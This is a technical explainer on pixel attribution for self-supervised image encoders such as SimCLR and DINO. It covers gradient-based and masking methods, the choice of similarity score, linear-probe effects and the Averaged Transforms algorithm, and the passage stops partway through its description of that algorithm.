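# Explaining self-supervised image encoders with transformation averaging and pixel attribution

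## Contrastive image encoders and pixel attribution

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, which other programs use to classify, search or segment pictures. A self-supervised encoder learns to do this without human labels. The most common training method makes two randomly altered copies of a photograph and adjusts the network until their embeddings are nearly the same.

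Pixel attribution techniques give each pixel or region of an image a number for how much it contributes to a network's output. Together, these numbers form an attribution map. Researchers built most of these techniques for classifiers, which output a score for each class, such as "dog" or "bus". A self-supervised encoder has no class scores, so a smaller literature adapts the techniques to embeddings. The central paper in that literature, by Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), has two rather different versions: a preprint of June 2022, *Visualizing and Understanding Self-Supervised Vision Learning*, and a revision of December 2023, *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*.

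### One photograph through a two-view model

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the easiest training method to follow. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, SimCLR randomly augments it twice to produce two views. Each time, it crops the photograph, enlarges the crop back to full size, sometimes flips it, then distorts its colours and blurs it. One view might show only the dog's head in greenish light, and the other the whole animal, slightly out of focus.

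Both views pass through the same encoder, by default a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), which gives each view an embedding $h$ of 2,048 numbers. A small network called the projection head then maps $h$ to a shorter vector of 128 numbers:

$$z = g(h) = W^{(2)}\,\sigma(W^{(1)}h).$$

Here $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The similarity score of two views is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=u^\top v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

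A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views. For a view $i$ and its partner $j$ from the same photograph, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss falls when the partner takes a larger share of that sum, so training pulls the two dog views together and pushes all other photographs away. With the default batch of 4,096 photographs, each pair has 8,190 views to stand out against. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. At $\tau=0.1$, a view with similarity 0.8 weighs about 400 times as much as one with similarity 0.2; at $\tau=1$ it weighs less than twice as much.

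The augmentations determine what the encoder learns to ignore. Two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. An encoder trained only on crops could therefore match views by colour and learn little about objects such as dogs. Colour would then be a shortcut, a feature that works on the training data for a reason unrelated to the intended task. Colour distortion blocks this shortcut. When the same group raised the distortion from one eighth to full strength, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, the usual benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same change lowered an ordinary supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

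### Relatives of SimCLR

An encoder can trivially satisfy the objective of pulling views together by giving every image the same embedding, which is called collapse. SimCLR avoids collapse by pushing different images apart, which is what makes a model contrastive in the strict sense. Four other methods that recur in the attribution literature handle collapse differently.

- MoCo v3, from Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, keeps a loss of SimCLR's form but compares each view with the output of a second encoder, a slow-moving average of the first.
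- Barlow Twins, from Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), minimises $\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$, where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation across the batch between the $i$-th number for one view and the $j$-th number for the other.
- SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, passes one view through an extra "prediction" network, maximises its cosine with the other view, and treats that other view as a constant when it computes gradients.
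- DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trains a student network to reproduce the output distribution of a teacher, itself a moving average of the student, and re-centres and sharpens the teacher's output to prevent collapse.

Only SimCLR and MoCo v3 are strictly contrastive. Barlow Twins, SimSiam and DINO have no term that pushes one image away from another, although Zbontar and colleagues point out that the second term of the Barlow Twins loss plays a similar role. SimSiam avoids collapsing to a constant output by blocking gradients through one of the two views. When Chen and He let gradients flow through both, the loss quickly reached its minimum and accuracy fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

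The literature uses these terms more loosely. In their 2022 preprint, Sammani and colleagues count SimSiam among contrastive models and call its prediction network a projection head. In Chen and He's design, the projection head comes before the prediction network and handles both views. Anyone reproducing a map "at the projection head" of SimSiam should check which of the two layers is meant. The term "two-view model" covers the whole group, whether or not every model in it is called contrastive.

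### Before or after the projection head

Practitioners usually discard the projection head after training and keep $h$, which works better. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that $h$ outperformed $g(h)$ by more than 10 points. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) compared layers across several methods and found gaps of up to about 30 points on ImageNet. These results seem odd at first, because the loss directly optimises the head's output.

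This is probably because the head strips out information. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues tested this by training small classifiers on each vector to detect which alteration an image had undergone. For the last three rows, they had added the alteration being detected to the training augmentations.

| Alteration to detect | Guessing (%) | From $h$ (%) | From $g(h)$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
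| Rotation (four angles) | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or noisy | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or Sobel-filtered (edges only) | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Information about rotation can be read from $h$ but is almost entirely lost in $g(h)$. Information about greyscale remains in both, so the head's invariance is far from complete. Invariance here means that the output stays nearly the same when the image changes in a given way. Bordes and colleagues saw a similar pattern with rendered 3D objects whose pose and lighting they controlled, and the head accounted for much of the invariance.

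*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives a more direct measurement. With a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, rotated copies of an image spread about 22 times less after the head than before it. The head had more outputs than the encoder (2,048 against 512), so a shortage of output dimensions cannot explain the compression. However, the figure is based on only 15 images, and distances between classes also shrank, by a factor of 3.9. Not all heads compress, either. Chaudhry reports that in VICReg, a relative of Barlow Twins that also penalises correlated outputs, the head spreads the data over more dimensions.

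An attribution map therefore depends on the layer where similarity is measured. Suppose someone wants to know whether an encoder uses coat colour to match two pictures of cats. After the head, the similarity score may hardly respond to colour, because training rewarded ignoring it, and the map will leave colour out. Before the head, colour may still matter a good deal, and a breed classifier built on $h$ could rely on it. The two maps are not interchangeable, because the one after the head describes the match that training enforced and the one before it describes the representation that a user of the encoder receives.

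### ResNet-50 and the encoders of 2026

Much of the attribution work of 2022 and 2023 used ResNet-50 encoders with about 23 million parameters. The field has since moved to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute an embedding for each patch and one for the whole image. *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) scaled up DINOv2 and added "Gram anchoring", which keeps the pattern of similarities between patches from decaying over long training runs. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for DINOv2, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

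Few people run that model directly. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, uses four smaller versions distilled from it, with 86 to 307 million parameters, and reports a training set of 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Specialist encoders also use its training method. *HERO* (2026), for example, applies Gram anchoring to microscope slides of tumours. *CODI* (October 2026), a new method, is compared with DINOv2, DINOv3 and the image-text model SigLIP2.

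The older results therefore describe small models of a kind that is no longer standard, and at least two details may not apply to newer models. DINO-type training matches output distributions, so an analyst who compares two embeddings by their cosine is choosing a measure that does not appear in the loss. Vision transformers also tend to use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, which matters for one of the attribution methods below.

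### Pixel attribution on an ordinary classifier

Let $c(I)$ be a classifier's score for "dog" on an image $I$, and $I_i$ the value of pixel $i$. The simplest map is the gradient, $\partial c/\partial I_i$: how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Multiplying by the pixel gives input times gradient,

$$I_i\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial I_i}.$$

In a linear model with no constant term, these products add up to the score, so each one is the pixel's exact contribution. In a deep network they are approximations, and a black pixel (value zero) always gets zero, however much it matters. "Saliency" can refer to either map, and the 2023 revision by Sammani and colleagues uses it for the product.

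Raw gradients look noisy, because the score wobbles over tiny changes of the input. SmoothGrad averages the wobble away by adding random noise to the image $n$ times and taking the mean gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial c}{\partial I_i}(I+\varepsilon_m),\qquad \varepsilon_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Saturation is a separate problem. Imagine a score that rises with the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At brightness 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel produced the entire score. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging along a straight path from a baseline image $I'$, often plain black, to the real one:

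$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(I_i-I'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial c}{\partial I_i}\big(I'+\alpha(I-I')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying by the brightness of 2 gives the right answer, 1. In general, the attributions sum to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=c(I)-c(I')$, which is called the completeness property. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the integral adds up every change in the score along the path. The attributions are relative to the chosen baseline, so a different baseline gives a different map.

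Guided backpropagation changes the gradient computation itself. An ordinary backward pass carries a signal $R$ from the output towards the pixels, and a ReLU blocks it wherever the unit's input $a$ was negative. The guided version also blocks the signal wherever it is itself negative:

$$R_{\text{in}}=\mathbf 1[a>0]\;\mathbf 1[R_{\text{out}}>0]\;R_{\text{out}}.$$

The maps are sharp, though critics dispute how much they show about the trained network. The rule also relies on ReLUs, so a transformer without them needs a substitute.

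Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer and leaves the pixels alone. Such a layer holds $K$ activation maps $A^k$, small grids that record where in the image some learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the $P$ grid positions, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

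The 2022 preprint uses this form, which clips the sum at zero, while the 2023 revision clips the weights $\alpha_k$ instead. Both versions give a coarse map, because the last grid of a ResNet-50 is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image and each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth blobs in published figures are enlargements of this coarse map.

The remaining two methods need no gradients, only the ability to run the model. Occlusion covers one region at a time with a grey or black square and records the drop, $c(I)-c(I_{\text{covered}})$. Both versions of the Sammani paper use a 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time, which comes to 441 runs for a 224-pixel image. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into patches of similar colour, switches random subsets of them off, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the on-off pattern $q_m\in\{0,1\}^d$:

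$$\min_{w_0,w}\;\sum_m \pi_m\big(c(I_{q_m})-w_0-w^\top q_m\big)^2.$$

The weight $\pi_m$ is larger for patterns that leave more of the image intact, and the coefficient $w_r$ is the attribution of patch $r$. LIME can assign importance to patches that matter only in combination, which covering one square at a time can miss, but its linear model has to split that importance between them.

### No class score, and two images

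Every formula above starts from $c$, but an encoder outputs 2,048 unnamed numbers. A map for one of them would correctly explain a value that the analyst has no reason to study. The analyst first has to turn the embedding into a single number worth explaining, usually a similarity score.

That choice brings in the second difficulty, because a similarity score depends on two images. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for their embeddings, $\hat h_1$ and $\hat h_2$ for the same vectors scaled to length one, and $s$ for their cosine. Then

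$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_1}=\frac{\hat h_2-s\,\hat h_1}{\lVert h_1\rVert}.$$

The map for the first image therefore depends on the second image, so the same dog gets a different map when paired with another dog than when paired with a lawn. The gradient of $s$ with respect to $h_1$ has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}/\lVert h_1\rVert$, which shrinks to zero as $s$ approaches 1. When an image is compared with itself, every pixel's gradient is exactly zero. Two-view training pushes $s$ towards 1 for views of the same photograph, so plain gradients are weakest for the pairs the model matches best.

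In the 2023 revision, Sammani and colleagues argue that single-image methods give inaccurate explanations here because they assume independent inputs. This claim is somewhat too strong for gradients, since $\hat h_2$ appears in the formula. However, separate maps for each image do not show which parts the model matched. If both maps highlight a dog's head and paws, a reader still cannot tell whether the model matched head with head or head with paws.

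## Choosing what to explain when there are no classes

Picking a single coordinate is a poor way to get one number from an embedding, even in models designed to give coordinates separate meanings. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it) with a penalty that pushes each coordinate to track one property, such as a shape's position or size. They then drew a map for every coordinate and compared the maps. A stronger penalty made the maps slightly more distinct on handwritten digits, but more alike on a dataset of simple shapes, where the rank correlation between penalty strength and map similarity was 0.43. The likely reason is that a shape's edges reveal both its position and its size, so two coordinates with different meanings can depend on the same pixels.

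Researchers therefore compare the whole embedding $z$, which can be taken either before or after the projection head, with some fixed vector $v$. The main candidates are all versions of the dot product $v^\top z$, and some scale $z$ to length one first.

| Number to explain | Fixed vector $v$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with a second view | The second view's embedding, at length one | Which pixels affect how well these two images match? |
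| Dot product with a copy | The image's own embedding | Which pixels give the image the embedding it has? |
| Similarity to one set minus similarity to another | Average direction of the first set minus that of the second | Which pixels make the image more like these pictures than those? |
| Self-supervised logit, relative to a neighbour | Weights of a group that training discovered | Which pixels set the image apart from its nearest neighbour? |
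| Logit of a linear classifier | Weights of a labelled class | Which pixels support "dog"? |

### The cosine of two views

In their 2023 revision, Sammani and colleagues explain the cosine similarity of two views, using both plain gradients and Averaged Transforms, their method of averaging gradients over augmentation strengths. Cosine similarity is a natural choice because SimCLR's loss uses it, but its gradient has two awkward properties, which follow from a short derivation.

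With hats again marking vectors scaled to length one, $s=\hat z_2^\top z_1/\lVert z_1\rVert$. Moving $z_1$ changes the numerator at the rate $\hat z_2$ and the denominator at the rate $\hat z_1$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_1}=\frac{\hat z_2}{\lVert z_1\rVert}-\frac{\hat z_2^\top z_1}{\lVert z_1\rVert^2}\,\hat z_1=\frac{\hat z_2-s\,\hat z_1}{\lVert z_1\rVert}.$$

The subtraction removes the part of $\hat z_2$ that points along $z_1$. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient's length as the sine of the angle between the embeddings, divided by the length of $z_1$. The sine appears because the squared length of the numerator is $1-2s^2+s^2=1-s^2$. By the chain rule, multiplying this gradient by the encoder's derivatives gives the gradient with respect to the pixels.

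The gradient vanishes at $s=1$, and at $s=0.99$ it has only about 14% of the length it would have at $s=0$. Plotting software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which hides how weak the signal is. The remaining gradient points along $\hat z_2-s\hat z_1$, the part of $\hat z_2$ orthogonal to $\hat z_1$. A gradient map for two well-matched views therefore shows the pixels that could make their embeddings still more similar, which a reader could easily mistake for the pixels that made the views match.

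The other awkward property is that multiplying the embedding by its gradient, coordinate by coordinate, always gives a total of zero:

$$z_1^\top\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_1}=\frac{z_1^\top\hat z_2-s\,z_1^\top\hat z_1}{\lVert z_1\rVert}=\frac{s\lVert z_1\rVert-s\lVert z_1\rVert}{\lVert z_1\rVert}=0.$$

The cosine ignores length, so stretching $z_1$ does not change the score $s$. The products of each coordinate and its gradient therefore sum to zero whether $s$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and they cannot divide the score among the coordinates. At the pixels, the sum is exactly zero only if the encoder's output grows in proportion to its input, as in a ReLU network without bias terms. Methods that distribute a fixed total backwards through the layers face this problem directly, so *HiLRP* (2026) treats the denominator of the cosine as a constant.

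A two-dimensional example makes both properties concrete. Take $z_1=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $z_2=(1,0)$. Their cosine is 0.6.

| Number to explain | Gradient for $z_1$ | $z_1$ times gradient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with $z_2$ | (0.128, −0.096) | (0.384, −0.384) | 0 |
| Cosine with $z_2$, denominator held constant | (0.2, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Dot product with $z_2$ | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
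| Cosine with a fixed copy of $z_1$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Dot product with a fixed copy of $z_1$ | (3, 4) | (9, 16) | 25 |

In the top row, the second coordinate gets −0.384 although $z_2$ is zero there. That is correct for the cosine, because raising this coordinate turns $z_1$ away from $z_2$. Raising it doesn't change the dot product, so the coordinate gets zero when the dot product is used instead.

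### The dot product with a fixed copy

Crabbé and van der Schaar arrived at the dot product by starting from an ordinary classifier. Suppose it gives class $j$ the probability $f_j(x)$ for an image $x$. An analyst could draw a map for every class and average the maps, weighting each by its probability. With 1,000 classes that takes 1,000 maps. If the attribution method is linear, meaning that the map of a sum of outputs is the sum of their maps, a single map of the following function gives the same average:

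$$g_x(\tilde x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde x).$$

Here $x$ stays fixed and only $\tilde x$ varies. The formula still works when the $f_j$ are coordinates of an embedding instead of probabilities. It is then the dot product of $f(\tilde x)$ with the fixed embedding $f(x)$. A unit that is inactive for this image has $f_j(x)=0$ and contributes nothing, while a strongly active unit gets more weight. Rotating the embedding space leaves the map unchanged, because rotations preserve dot products.

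Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients are linear in this sense. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM discard negative values along the way, so they are not: an analyst can run them on $g_x$, but the result is no longer a weighted average of the coordinates' maps. When the method also has the completeness property, the attributions add up to the squared length of the embedding minus a baseline term. For Integrated Gradients with baseline image $\bar x$,

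$$\sum_i b_i=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-f(x)^\top f(\bar x).$$

A dot-product attribution map scores pixels by their effect on the embedding's length as well as its direction. When Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs had slightly shorter embeddings than the training images, and photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, had much shorter ones. The map may therefore highlight pixels that make an image resemble the training images, even if they barely change the embedding's direction.

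Whether that is an error depends on how the embedding will be used. An image search that ranks results by cosine never uses the embedding's length, so a map that credits pixels for increasing the length would mislead its operators. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) studies attribution for models that normalise their outputs in this way. On synthetic tasks with inputs known to be irrelevant, standard attribution placed up to 72% of its mass on those inputs. The paper also proves that any single number summarising a normalised prediction has points where it registers no change. The cosine's zero gradient for identical images is one example, and using a different single number would only change where such points occur.

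*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) describes intermediate similarity scores for search, which divide by the length of only the query or only the document. For an attribution map, dividing by the length of the changing embedding removes the credit for length, while dividing by the length of the fixed copy only rescales the whole map.

The zero gradient is also less of an obstacle for methods that make large changes to the image. Covering a dog's head, for example, moves the embedding enough that its cosine with the original falls measurably below 1. RELAX relies on this drop when it masks random parts of an image and compares embeddings. Integrated Gradients also works with the cosine, since most of its path lies far from the original image.

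Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their maps on a denoising autoencoder for handwritten digits, a heartbeat autoencoder and a small SimCLR model trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced the highest-scoring inputs with a baseline value and measured how far the embedding moved. It moved sharply for the first few inputs, then more slowly, and always much further than when they replaced random inputs. Integrated Gradients did best on all three models. This confirms that the maps find inputs the embedding depends on, although the test counts changes in the embedding's length as much as changes in its direction.

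Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four encoders trained on the same digits. One had learned to reproduce its input, another to remove noise, another to fill in missing parts, and the last to classify digits from labels. For each test image, they made one attribution map per encoder and correlated the maps pixel by pixel. The average correlations ranged from 0.31 (between the reproducing and filling-in encoders) to 0.44 (between the reproducing and classifying encoders). They compared this with the agreement between two people's eye movements over the same picture, and concluded that encoders trained on different tasks rely on different pixels. The noise-removing encoder concentrated on small connected patches, while the classifier depended on a few scattered pixels. Although only the classifier was trained with labels, its maps agreed with the other encoders' maps about as well as those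 maps agreed with one another.

The conclusion is plausible, but the correlations alone do not establish how much of the difference comes from the task. The comparison does not report the correlation between two encoders trained on the same task from different random starts. If that were also about 0.4, the task would explain little of the difference. The images are also tiny greyscale digits, which are very different from the photographs that two-view models handle.

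### Similarity to one set of images but not another

Similarity to oneself is a hard quantity to interpret. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, point out that a pixel can score highly for keeping a dog's embedding away from meaningless regions of the space, far from any real photograph. A user more often wants to know why the encoder places this picture near dogs and not near cats. Their method, COCOA, lets the user choose both sides of that comparison: a corpus $C$ of images to be similar to and a foil $F$ of images to be different from. The number to explain is

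$$\gamma(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(x),f(c)\big)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{u\in F}\cos\big(f(x),f(u)\big)=\hat z^\top v,$$

where $v$ is the average unit embedding of the corpus minus that of the foil. The gradient, $(v-\gamma\hat z)/\lVert z\rVert$, has the same form as before, so embedding times gradient still adds up to zero. It does not normally vanish for an image that belongs to the corpus, though, because $\hat z$ would have to lie exactly along $v$.

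If the corpus contains only the image itself, the corpus's cosine term contributes no gradient and the whole map comes from the foil. With $z_1=(3,4)$ as its own corpus and $(1,0)$ as the foil, the gradient is $(-0.128,\,0.096)$, which is the cosine gradient from the table with its signs reversed. Methods based on masking avoid this problem.

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on SimCLR trained on ImageNet, SimSiam trained on CIFAR-10, and a supervised network for bone X-rays. Each corpus held 100 images of one class, and the foil held 1,500 random training images. To judge a map, they blurred its top-ranked pixels step by step and tracked the probability a linear classifier gave the corpus class. A good map makes this probability fall quickly, which gives a low "deletion" score. Restoring the top pixels to a blurred image should make it rise quickly, which gives a high "insertion" score. The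 results below are for images from the corpus class. The maps come from RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and scores each pixel by the results when it is visible.

| Number to explain | SimCLR insertion | SimCLR deletion | X-ray insertion | X-ray deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with own copy | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| Cosine with own copy, minus foil | 0.424 | 0.141 | 0.730 | 0.534 |
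| Corpus only | 0.394 | 0.166 | 0.701 | 0.617 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.840 | 0.415 |
| Random map | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

The corpus alone does no better than the image's own copy, so the gain depends on the foil. Part of COCOA's advantage may come from the test, because a classifier's probability for "dog" already depends on how the dog score compares with other classes, which favours a map that also makes a comparison. With Integrated Gradients on SimSiam, COCOA scored worse on insertion than the image's own copy (0.386 against 0.403).

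The difference is clearer when the corpus comes from another class, as when a user asks which parts of a dog picture look like a cat. On SimSiam with RISE, the insertion score was 0.107 for COCOA, 0.070 for a random map and 0.039 for self-similarity, which compares the image with its own copy. Self-similarity is the wrong measure for this question and scores worse than chance because the pixels that define a dog's embedding tend to move it away from cats.

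COCOA can also compare an augmented picture with its original. Lin and colleagues tested this on a few images with SimCLR, using the original as the corpus and random photographs as the foil. For an English springer spaniel, the map highlighted the face in every version that the classifier still recognised. After a 90-degree rotation, which was not used in SimCLR's training, the classifier labelled the dog a llama and the map highlighted its body instead. When they removed the pipes from a picture of a French horn, the map shifted to the player's face. These selected examples do not prove that the change of region caused the errors, but they suggest which features keep an image recognisable as its class after augmentation.

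CLIP embeds images and captions in the same space, so the corpus can be a sentence. Lin and colleagues used captions such as "This is a photo of a dog", with a caption about a cat as the foil, and the resulting map covered the dog. In a landscape, they could highlight either the mountain or the clouds by swapping the two captions. For the image encoders in the experiments above, a user has to collect example pictures instead, although a corpus of 20 images gave results similar to those of larger ones. Lin and colleagues note that the method cannot explain similarity to a corpus about which the model has learned nothing. It still produces a map in that case, so the user has to check separately that the encoder recognises the concept.

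### Subtracting the nearest neighbour

Some self-supervised methods produce their own output scores. SeLa and SCAN sort images into groups discovered during training, and RotNet predicts how far an image has been rotated. Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, use these scores in place of class scores. For each image, they find its nearest neighbour in the layer before the output and subtract the neighbour's logits (its raw output scores) to emphasise what is unique to the image. They then explain the group with the highest remaining score.

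The supplementary pseudocode subtracts the embeddings first and then applies the output layer. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, this gives $W(z-z_N)+b$, where $z_N$ is the neighbour's embedding, while applying the layer before subtracting gives $W(z-z_N)$. The extra $b$ can change which group scores highest, so anyone reproducing the maps should check which version the code uses.

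Attribution guided factorization then carries the explanation back to the pixels. At each layer it proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the current attribution among the layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions, which keeps the total constant.
2. It uses the sign of a map to split the image positions into foreground and background, and computes an average feature vector for each part.
3. It expresses every position as a mixture of those two averages, by least squares, and takes the foreground weight minus the background weight. It does this for both the activations and their gradients.
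4. It adds the positive parts to the attribution, along with other correction terms, and subtracts a constant so that the total stays the same.

Gur and colleagues removed pixels from the lowest-ranked upwards and measured how long the model's prediction stayed the same, so higher scores are better. They compared subtracting the neighbour, ignoring it and adding it. They also ran all three variants with RAP, an older method that passes attribution backwards.

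| Model and method | Subtract neighbour | Add neighbour | No neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, attribution guided factorization | 37.8 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| SeLa, RAP | 37.2 | 36.3 | 34.5 |
| SCAN, attribution guided factorization | 38.1 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| SCAN, RAP | 37.4 | 36.8 | 34.8 |

Subtracting the neighbour ranks best in every row, but adding it gives more than half as much improvement. If subtraction helped by isolating what is unique to an image, adding a similar image should have made the maps worse. The results are therefore better evidence for using the neighbour than for the stated reason for subtracting it.

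The procedure would do little for a plain gradient, because the neighbour's logits are constants with zero derivative and could affect only the choice of group. They matter more in attribution guided factorization, where the starting values depend on all the logits. The approach also needs a training task with meaningful outputs, which SimCLR, Barlow Twins and SimSiam lack.

### A linear classifier on the frozen encoder

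The remaining option is to reintroduce classes by freezing the encoder, training a linear classifier on its embeddings, and explaining the logit $w_c^\top z$ of class $c$. Every standard attribution method then applies, and for linear methods the map is the sum of the maps of the embedding's coordinates, weighted by the entries of $w_c$. This approach requires labelled images, and the resulting map depends on the classifier as well as the encoder.

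That dependence is large. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on identical frozen encoders with two different losses. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one and depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector $\Delta$ to the weights of every class therefore shifts all logits by $\Delta^\top z$ and leaves every prediction unchanged, but the attribution map now explains $(w_c+\Delta)^\top z$.

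Suppose an image has the embedding $(3,4)$ and the classifier has weights $(2,0)$ for "dog" and $(0,1)$ for "cat". The logits are 6 and 4, and the dog logit comes entirely from the first coordinate. Adding $\Delta=(0,5)$ to both sets of weights changes the logits to 26 and 24 but leaves the probabilities the same. The first coordinate now contributes 6 to the dog logit and the second contributes 20. Because the probabilities are the same, the cross-entropy loss is too, so it can't be used to choose between the two classifiers.

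Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers with identical predictions for a real encoder and tested their attribution maps on grids of images from different classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. One classifier scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom because it treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, so a shift that raises the "cat" logit for a dog picture increases the loss. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which also divides a score backwards through the layers, the grid scores for ResNet-50 encoders rose considerably.

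| Encoder | Cross-entropy (%) | Binary cross-entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 | 92 |
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL (a relative of SimSiam) | 48 | 66 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |

Vision transformers also improved, with gains of 4.8 to 11.7 points for DINO across three attribution methods designed for transformers. Accuracy changed little, going from 77.2% to 77.6% for DINO and from 76.3% to 75.1% for MoCo v3. Input times gradient and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks, whose layers allow the whole computation to be summarised as one linear map for each image.

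The cross-entropy map can be perfectly accurate about a logit that contains an arbitrary shift, so a higher grid score does not mean that a map explains its logit more accurately. Explaining the difference between the dog logit and the average logit would also cancel $\Delta$, just as COCOA's foil cancels any direction common to both sets of images.

Gairola and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a three-layer one made of B-cos layers. With Integrated Gradients on DINO, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1% and the grid score from 70% to 89%. Ordinary three-layer classifiers lowered the grid scores on ImageNet, so extra layers alone do not help. Across all these tests, how the classifier was trained affected the maps more than how the encoder was trained. Comparisons of DINO with MoCo that use such maps should therefore train both classifiers with the same design and loss, preferably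 binary cross-entropy.

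## Averaging gradients over augmentation strengths

The gradient map of the cosine similarity between a photograph's embedding and that of its augmented copy depends on how strong the augmentation is. If the copy of a dog picture is 10% darker than the original, the two embeddings are nearly identical and the gradient is close to zero. If the copy is 80% darker, the dog's eyes may be indistinguishable from its fur, and the gradient then shows how pixels affect similarity to a picture without visible eyes. Someone who wants to know how the encoder responds to darkening in general has no reason to prefer either map. Training doesn't single out one strength either, because methods like SimCLR draw a new random strength for each view.

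In their 2022 preprint, Sammani and colleagues proposed Averaged Transforms, which averages the gradient over a series of augmentation strengths. Some figures in the preprint label the method "Integrated Transforms". The revision keeps the method and defines it more formally.

### The algorithm

Take an augmentation $T$ and split it into versions of increasing strength, $t^1,\dots,t^Z$. Let $I_1$ be the photograph, $I_2$ a second copy of it, and $f$ the encoder, with or without its projection head. The method has four steps:

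1. Apply $t^z$ to the second copy and compute the similarity score $S_z=\cos\big(f(I_1),f(t^z(I_2))\big)$.
2. Trace $S_z$ back to the pixels of both images, which gives one gradient per image.
3. Do this for every strength and average the gradients of each image separately.
4. Multiply each average by the corresponding image, pixel by pixel.

For image $k$, which is 1 or 2, the result is

$$M_k = I_k\odot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial S_z}{\partial I_k},$$

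where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If $Z=1$, this is ordinary input times gradient for a pair of images.

The preprint caps the range at the highest strength that does not distort the image. It gives no numerical test for distortion, so the analyst decides where the range ends.

### The blend used in practice

Producing ten graded versions of an augmentation takes separate code for each type. Sammani and colleagues use a shortcut that works for all of them: they apply the augmentation once, at full strength, and mix the result with the original. If $I_2$ now stands for the fully augmented picture, the intermediate pictures are

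$$o_\rho=\rho I_1+(1-\rho)I_2,$$

with $\rho$ falling from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.1. At $\rho=0.7$, every pixel is 70% original and 30% augmented.

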